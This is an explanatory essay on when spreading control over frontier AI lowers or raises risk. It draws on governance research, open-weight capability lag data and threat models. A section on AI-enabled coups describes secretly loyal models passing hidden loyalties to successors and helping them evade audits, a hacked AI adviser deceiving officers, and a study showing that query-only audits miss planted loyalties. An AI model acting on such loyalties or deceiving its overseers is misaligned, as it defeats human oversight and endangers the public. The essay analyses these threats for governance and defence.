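# When does spreading control over powerful AI reduce risk and when does it raise it

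## What it means to spread control over powerful AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them and set the terms of their use. Who should hold that power is one of the central disputes in AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions around AI. Some people fear that one company, government or small group will control the most powerful systems, with nobody able to check it. Others fear that too many people will have systems capable of mass harm. Both groups want to prevent a catastrophe, but their fears support opposite policies.

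So we need to know when spreading control makes catastrophe less likely. AI has little history to learn from, but people have long divided dangerous powers among themselves, and social scientists have studied the results in states, militias, armies, federations and villages that share a fishery. To use that research, we first have to specify what is being spread and to whom.

### Why both fears have serious defenders

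Two open letters from July 2026 show the current dispute. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. The signatories argue that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", and that wide access lets more people find and fix flaws. They also concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

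The letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed four days later, with signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were concerned about competition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". A sole developer would not face this pressure from rivals.

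Individuals often hold both fears. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and answered the open-weights letter in a statement on the company's website. He worries most that an authoritarian government could build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. His secondary worry is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thinks open-weight models may be riskier because nobody can withdraw them. He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to roll out. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an interviewer that he fears control by a handful of companies or people, and also fears AI escaping human control. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be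 centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he thinks fear of AI escaping control could lead to control by a few, because frightened people will trade a lot of liberty for safety.

Much of the disagreement is about how much damage one holder could do with one system. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and author, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He adds in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that his preference for many AIs would change if he believed that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* starts from roughly that possibility. If building an unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people in all areas) is much easier than building a safe one, and computing power becomes cheap enough for individuals, then development looks "much more likely to go existentially badly" once more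 than a few well-resourced actors can do it.

Another, older argument for decentralization has little to do with catastrophe. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, so many parallel experiments discover more than one central plan would, and users can abandon the experiments that fail. This seems right for most products, but it assumes that everyone survives the failures, which is in dispute when a product could help start a pandemic.

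### The layers of control

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, points out that the two July letters conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns customisable models throughout the economy and the other concerns the few most advanced systems. A government could grant both requests. Scott fears that AI would then be embedded everywhere while a small group of companies helped write the rules for the frontier.

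At least five things can spread, and they need not spread together.

The most physical layer is chips and data centres, usually called compute. Governments already pool some of it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the US National AI Research Resource and the European EuroHPC initiative, which offer publicly funded computing capacity to a broad set of users. A share of this capacity helps a university laboratory but doesn't make it a frontier developer.

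Next comes the ability to train a model, which takes compute, data and skilled people. Engineers can now split one training run across many sites, but this spreads control only if new actors gain the ability to train. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two effects. Leading companies can get around local limits on electricity and keep scaling, which reinforces their dominance. A broader set of actors might also pool their own hardware, possibly including consumer graphics chips, and train advanced systems without any big company.

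The weights are a third layer. Anyone who has the weights file and enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. Access to a model that someone else runs gives much less control. A customer of a closed model can use it, but the provider can watch for abuse, refuse requests and cut the customer off. Hundreds of millions of people could have this kind of access while one firm still made every important decision.

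The remaining form of control is the right to decide how people may use a system. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) compares giving this right to the provider that develops the model with giving it to the organisation that deploys it. The provider knows the model best and can act before a dangerous capability spreads, but it doesn't see or bear the full consequences of each use, a failure the paper calls "authority without consequence". In practice, the right is already divided. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) follows a chain from the model to the compute, the application and the deployment, across national borders, and finds no organisation that holds all of it. When a model's weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

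People arguing about "democratising" AI often conflate these layers. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separate four meanings of the word: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. They warn that these goals sometimes conflict, and that giving more people access to AI is not the same as giving them a say in how it is governed. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of conflict, because it spreads use and development but prevents any public body, however democratic, from changing its decision about that model later.

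### Concentrated, joint and separate control

The word "control" is also ambiguous. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A company can firmly control its model while the public has no control over how it affects their lives. So it helps to specify who decides and whether they can decide alone.

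Control is concentrated when one person, firm or government can decide alone how to use the most powerful AI, and nobody else has a comparable system. Control is joint when several parties share authority over the same system, so that important uses need the consent of more than one. Control is separate when several parties each have a powerful system and can use it without the others' consent. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more parties, each with separate control over it.

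"Decentralized" can describe either joint or separate control of an AI. Suppose three governments have paid for a model that can design vaccines and could also design viruses. Under joint control, the weights stay in a single guarded data centre, and the model does biological work only when all three governments approve. Under separate control, each government takes home a copy. If one government turns reckless, the other two can stop it only under joint control. Under separate control, the least careful government sets the level of risk for everyone. Joint control has its own drawbacks. One stubborn government can hold up a vaccine, and whoever commands the guards at the data centre might ignore the approval rule and take the only copy. If each government had its own copy, someone who seized one would still face two governments with the same model.

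The published literature has the same ambiguity. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022), written from a blockchain company, uses "decentralized AI" largely for forms of joint control in which members vote on which projects to fund and who may use the results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses nearly the same word for a kind of training that could drive proliferation.

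Clifton and his co-authors also noted that joint control can break down. Suppose a voting group discovers a technique that could plausibly lead to AGI. The members have to know about the technique to vote on it, so any of them could leak it to someone who will use it alone. Control can also become concentrated in one person. Because accounts on a blockchain are anonymous, one person can hold many of them and outvote everyone else while the group still appears to share power.

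Real cases mix these kinds of control. Several companies may hold rival models, which is separate control, while each company's board, regulator and staff all have some power to block its decisions.

### Terms from the study of states and commons

Much of the relevant evidence comes from political science, which has its own vocabulary. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others, such as private guards, may use force only because the state permits it. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, above all to tax, administer, police and protect. A failed state can no longer keep order or provide basic services over much of its territory. Warlords, leaders who hold territory or resources by private armed force and answer to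 no higher authority, often take control there.

A second body of research concerns sharing without a single ruler. Polycentric governance means rule by several centres of authority that are formally independent, overlap, and take account of one another under shared rules. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren gave the idea its standard form in 1961, writing about American metropolitan areas. They argued that overlapping towns, school districts and water authorities, which reformers considered chaotic, could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another and had somewhere to take their disputes. Elinor Ostrom later won a Nobel prize for work that applied the idea to common-pool resources such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes for others.

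Polycentric governance and warlordism both involve many centres of authority, but they differ in whether those centres share rules that someone can enforce.

### The harms at stake

In an essay of January 2026, which Gizmodo quoted, Amodei listed among his concerns "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". Adding war between the holders gives four harms that a change in control might affect:

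1. Seizure of power. A person or small group uses AI to take control of a state, or of more than one, and escapes all checks. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains why this could last: rulers who owe their position to AI can use the same advantage to entrench themselves. The culprit need not be a company. The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government.
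2. Misuse by a small group, for example a terrorist cell that gets help with a biological weapon.
3. War between holders, including a war that one side starts because it fears the other is about to pull ahead.
4. Loss of control over AI itself. A system pursues aims that its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. Chin and his co-authors use a broader sense, in which people can lose control of things they care about through AI far below superhuman level.

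Not every disaster along these routes is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish severe but recoverable harm from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. They also insist that evidence for one step along a route is not evidence for the whole route.

A single change can lower one of the four harms and raise another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers merging the largest Western training efforts into one allied public-private project. The merged project would have a clear lead, and so less reason to cut corners on safety and security, but it would also concentrate control further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that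 merging might make the weights harder to steal, which would slow proliferation. It might also alarm China into speeding up or even blockading Taiwan, which could raise the risk of war. Forethought's best guess, based on argument alone, was that a merger would do net harm because of the danger of concentrated power, though it called the answer very unclear.

### What human institutions can and cannot teach

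Evidence from human institutions is better than that, but it has weaknesses, including selection bias. Researchers can visit a fishery that has governed itself for centuries, but they may find no records of a village that ruined its fishery in a decade. The nuclear age has had only a few armed rivals, and we can't rerun it. A dangerous arrangement that has held for eighty years may be stable, or it may have lasted by luck.

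Most of the data are also observational, meaning that researchers record what happened rather than assign arrangements at random. Rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to split their armies, so a simple comparison might find more coups where armies are divided, even if dividing them helps prevent coups. Good studies try to correct for this, and some do it well, but a correlation between divided power and peace (or war) is never enough by itself to show that one causes the other.

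Powerful AI can spread much faster than military power. Raising an army takes years, but copying a model's weights takes only as long as transferring a file, and a leak can't be undone. Running the copy still takes chips, so compute behaves more like an ordinary scarce resource than weights do. When one user runs work on a busy data centre, less capacity is left for others, as in a fishery, whereas a thousand people can hold the same weights without depleting them.

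Easy copying also weakens the protection that human institutions get from differences among their members. Soldiers can desert or refuse to fire, and villages with different rules rarely fail at the same time. Copies of one model may share the same flaw, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. Speed matters too. Amodei imagined a country of AI systems able to take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours, and a council that meets monthly would fall far behind them.

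The comparisons are still useful. They can show that a mechanism exists, under what conditions it worked, and sometimes roughly how strong it was. Whether those conditions also hold for AI is a separate and often practical question. For example, if shared fisheries last only where fishers can see one another's catch, the next step is to find out whether rival governments can see one another's training runs.

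## How far control over frontier AI is already spread

As far as outsiders can tell, no single actor controlled frontier AI at the end of 2026. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell models of similar strength, and several Chinese developers give away the weights of models that are only some months behind. Chip manufacturing and sales to businesses are more concentrated. Nearly all of these developers depend on very few chip factories, and most business spending on models goes to the same three American companies.

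### Chips and data centres

Chip manufacture is the most concentrated layer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chip factories are much harder to copy than software, and China's best chips still trail despite years of heavy spending on its own factories. The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments could each interrupt the supply of the most advanced chips.

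Many more parties own finished chips, but ownership is very unequal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares measure where the hardware is, which can differ from who controls it, because a company can own a data centre abroad or rent time in someone else's.

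New capacity is also doubling every nine months, so most of the chips in use are recent, and anyone who loses access to new ones soon falls behind. This gives suppliers more leverage than they would have if chips stayed competitive for decades. The leverage works best against large users, because a data centre big enough for a frontier training run is visible to satellites and can draw as much electricity as a city. A server running a finished model is harder to detect because it looks like any other server.

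### The ability to train a frontier model

Control at the frontier is divided among separate companies, but very few of them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantive companies selling access to closed models, compared with far more open-weight developers. The lead changes often. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Google was closer to the top than it had been since February. Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

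Advocates of decentralization accept that chip manufacture and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen reached that conclusion in October 2026, when they mapped alternatives to concentrated AI for the Decentralization Research Center, using thirty-six interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They also concluded that working alternatives exist everywhere else.

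Releasing only a model's weights lets other people run and alter it, but not repeat the training that produced it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. If the developers stopped releasing weights, everyone else would keep the models they already had but fall further behind each month.

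### Training across scattered computers

People without a large data centre could try to pool many small ones, but communication between the chips makes this difficult. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a different slice of the data. After every step, they exchange and average their proposed adjustments to the model's parameters, so that each chip begins the next step with an identical model. A big run takes a huge number of steps, so the chips need extremely fast links, which in practice means one site or a few sites connected by dedicated cables.

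DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets sites exchange updates less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends the others only the difference between its old and new parameters. All sites restart from a model updated with the average of these differences. In the original experiments, which used eight workers and small models, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later projects also compress the differences. Those open to strangers have to screen contributions too, because a participant might send junk or try to sabotage the model.

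In May 2025 the American start-up Prime Intellect used scattered machines to produce INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The company took an existing Chinese open-weight model and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successes. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which each machine can do alone, so this kind of training suits slow connections. Building a model from scratch over such connections is harder. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described it as the largest run of this kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet connections. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023.

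By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, are around 2 × 10²⁵, some forty times more. Scattered training is therefore years behind the frontier. Prime Intellect trained its next, stronger model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 chips in a conventional cluster. A government would struggle to shut down a training run that doesn't depend on any one site, but for now it is easier to download a model at least as capable as any that such runs produce.

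### How far open-weight models lag

The weights of finished models have spread much further, and several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons, including an average over many months. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans.

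Two further measurements concern cyberattack skills. One is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The other is Epoch AI's, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), nine public and eight private.

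| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
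| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier vary partly because they are made on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because 29 days had passed. The lag drops with each strong release, then grows by a day per day until the next one. It also depends on which countries' models are counted. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, so an American customer who won't use Chinese models faces almost twice the gap.

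The choice of test matters at least as much. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on another index from the same testing company that Raschka relied on. That was above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The longer lag on private benchmarks is a reason not to conclude from this result alone that open models have caught up. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions much more easily than to questions they have never seen. Private tests are therefore probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, although eight tests are a small sample.

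How far open models lag behind closed ones also differs by skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. On simulated networks, which a model has to attack by itself over many steps, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. An attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence, because it comes from fewer tests and because a model that stalls partway may lack either cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders, and AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than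 the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A lag in months is also an awkward measure of how much weaker open models are, because the difference in what open and closed models can do can keep growing while the lag stays the same. Mozilla estimated that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

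The lag still matters a great deal because, while it lasts, only a few companies have a new capability, and they can monitor its use and withdraw it. They lose that control when a developer releases the weights of an equally strong model. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the period of exclusive control seems to have shortened for cyber capabilities, although Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's newer range.

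Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they make a file of about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But running a model that size takes a server full of expensive chips, so chip owners can still refuse to run it, though no single owner can stop it everywhere. Smaller models need less hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

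### Models that the laboratories keep internal

All of these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models, but the laboratories have better ones. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

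Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model that went on sale three months ago, and the laboratory had been running the closed model internally for four months before that. The published lag would be three months, but the laboratory reached that level seven months ago. Outsiders can't accurately calculate the full lag for real models, because laboratories don't usually announce when an internal model first reached a given level.

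A developer can also share a model with selected outsiders without selling it to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, say the defenders' head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai's next open-weight model arrived with comparable skills. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry's independent estimate is close to theirs.

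Mills reports that employees of both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. That would slow proliferation but also make control harder to observe. If one company had an internal model far better than its rivals', control could be concentrated even while public rankings showed three companies nearly tied.

### Paid access and everyday use

A widely repeated figure gives three companies 88% of the business market for language models, with Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. It comes from *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. Between 7 and 25 November 2025, they surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American enterprises and asked what share of their AI workload ran on each model. They weighted the answers by customer size and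 checked them against public financial information.

Menlo's figures are estimates of what American businesses spent on running models through the providers' interfaces, and they are a year old. They leave out consumers and the rest of the world. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which had the largest share. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. These three companies' shares alone (40%, 27% and 21%) give 2,770, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines, so errors of several points wouldn't change the basic result. But the lead has changed since 2023, when OpenAI had 50% of this market and Anthropic had 12%.

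Open-weight models look much more important by other measures. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are hardly typical, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. When it launched its first report on the subject, Mozilla estimated that open models account for roughly a third of real-world use but 4% of revenue. If both numbers are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. Much of the disagreement between the 88% figure and the OpenRouter rankings arises because Menlo measured spending, while OpenRouter measures the amount of text processed.

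A customer's options when a provider refuses service may matter more for control than either count. A closed provider can suspend any customer. A firm using an open-weight model can move to another host or buy its own hardware, though many businesses would find this slow and expensive. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the obstacle developers named most often was the cost of computing infrastructure.

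### What pulls control together and what pulls it apart

Economies of scale favour a few large developers. A training run costs the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the company with the most customers can most easily pay for the next run. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers mostly don't see when their models run on other people's machines.

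AI may also centralize decisions in the businesses that use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from Hayek's argument that central planning fails because knowledge is scattered. In their model, a headquarters and two managers, say of two cafés, decide who should own the cafés. Their choice depends on two quantities, λ and α. Coordination of both cafés by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could still earn without headquarters.

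Each party works harder when it expects more of the profit. Under the model's rule for dividing profits, and leaving out terms common to both cases, a manager's incentive to invest is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. Total output is also higher in that case, because central ownership always strengthens headquarters' incentive. If managers could earn 20% alone, coordination would have to raise the value of their effort by more than 60% for central ownership to motivate them more.

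The model treats Hayek's objection as a restriction on transferring knowledge. If the managers' local knowledge can't be transferred, headquarters gains nothing from owning the cafés and the managers should keep them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes this restriction by turning know-how into data. It also raises the number of sites that headquarters can keep track of. With N identical sites, of which headquarters can process K, centralization is better whenever λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). In a chain of 100 cafés, with α again at 20%, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about sixfold if headquarters can follow only 20 of them. If AI lets it follow all 100, a gain of a little over 20% is enough.

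The argument follows from its assumptions, but the evidence for it is weaker. The historical cases that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, such as a 1980s computer system that told Mrs. Fields Cookies shops when to mix dough, involve older information technology, and other firms presumably used computers to give local staff more freedom. They acknowledge that some factors favour local control: AI handles rare situations poorly, laws may require a human decision, and local judgement is valuable in turbulent times. Knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local managers.

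A firm can centralize its decisions without the AI industry being centralized. A supermarket chain, for example, could run every shop from head office with an open-weight model on its own servers. But if thousands of head offices rented the same three closed models, a few AI companies would gain some influence over decisions that local managers across the economy used to make. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model doesn't cover this possibility, but the spending figures make it a realistic concern.

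Falling costs, by contrast, spread control more widely. Mozilla calculates that the price of running the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. These trends give more people access to recent frontier capabilities, but they don't make it cheap to be at the frontier, where developers tend to spend any savings on a better model.

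Distillation also helps followers. A developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so gains some of its ability without repeating all of the research. This only works if the developer can query the stronger model. If the laboratories kept their best models internal, followers could not distill from them, and open-weight models might fall further behind even if their developers were just as skilled as before.

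Free release has the largest effect on control, and it depends on the choices of a few companies. Open models earn 4% of the revenue, which may not be enough to fund their successors. Interconnects treats their long-term future as more a question of economics than of ability. A company may have other reasons to give weights away, such as selling cloud computing or weakening a rival, but those reasons can change. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

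A few organizations still control chip manufacture, frontier training and the strongest internal models, although outsiders can't tell how evenly matched the leading laboratories' internal models are. Access to closed models is very widespread, but the providers can revoke it. Anyone with enough chips can run and alter a model some months behind the public frontier, and nobody can take that ability away. Whether the next generation spreads in the same way still depends on perhaps a dozen companies.

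## The danger of one controller and the danger of many

If one company or government pulled far ahead of everyone else, the main danger would be that it used its AI to take over. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed account of this danger. If thousands of people had AI that powerful, the main danger would be that one of them caused a disaster. The best-known arguments about this come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues, who wrote about dangerous technologies in general.

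### How one controller could seize power

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by soldiers or other elites, by force or the threat of it. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow the plotters or at least stay in their barracks, and afterwards civil servants and workers have to keep the country running. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

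Advanced AI could remove the need for human helpers. Forethought's April 2025 report assumes systems much more capable than those available at the time. They would surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

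The simplest route to a coup is to replace the people who might refuse to take part. Suppose tensions rise with a rival power and a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. Some of the robots will obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that the robots obey the head of state looks legitimate. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is. Only part of the army has to be automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup. Afterward, strikes would have little force if AI could do the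 strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even close allies.

A second route is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the military might eventually buy one. Even a careful inspection of that model could come too late, because every system that helped build it would have been working to get it past the inspection.

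*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) offers early evidence that secret loyalties are hard to find by querying a model. Auditors limited to queries detected few of the loyalties in specially built test models, while monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples. The monitoring result is encouraging only if someone independent can see the data. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out and rates insider threats as moderately likely. It adds that executives may face unprecedented temptation when capabilities jump.

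The third route requires only that a few people have much better AI than everyone else, even if the army uses none. If everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over, because others could use their own AI to stop it. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, self-accelerating AI research or a government merger could reduce the number of frontier projects. Within each project, fewer people might have full access. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored model on grounds of productivity, and a president could demand one on grounds of national security. Human researchers need access today, but wouldn't once AI did their work. This bears on the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping their strongest models internal, which would stop outsiders from misusing them but also widen the gap between a few insiders and everyone else.

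People with such an advantage could hack into military robots, disabling some and commandeering the rest. They could also use automated factories to build a private army before anyone noticed. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the army still consists of humans, but most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack the adviser so that it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

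The three routes also reinforce one another. In a scenario from Forethought, a US government project absorbs all frontier AI development in 2030 under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and it builds a secret loyalty into every later system. Outsiders can't find the loyalty because none of them has AI nearly as good. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

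Buying from several suppliers would help, but less than it seems if they all depend on the same AI. Two competing arms manufacturers might use the same company's model to design their drones. A hidden loyalty or a software flaw in that model could then affect both fleets. An official who only counted suppliers would miss that one company could control both.

Forethought supports all this with scenarios and doesn't estimate its probability. Sienicki and Sienicki object to inferring catastrophe from concentration alone, and think such an argument must also explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought explains both, but relies heavily on the assumption that auditors, rivals and governments have much weaker AI than the plotters. Where several companies have about equally capable AI, as the leading three appear to in public rankings, a rival's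 models could help inspect a suspicious system. A large lead is therefore a better warning sign than a small number of companies, although secret internal models make the lead hard to measure.

Current models matter for steps far smaller than running a country. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. At the other extreme, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

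### One disaster among many holders

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery.

Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. The US government might have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Eventually any good student could have destroyed a city, and at least a few people would have wanted to.

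Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

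Nick Bostrom calls the present way of governing the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal in secret. No institution reliably solves global coordination problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

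How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a virus that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation. A weapon that destroys only one city could still devastate civilisation if it were easy enough to make. If ten million people could build one and one in a million would use it, we should expect about ten destroyed cities.

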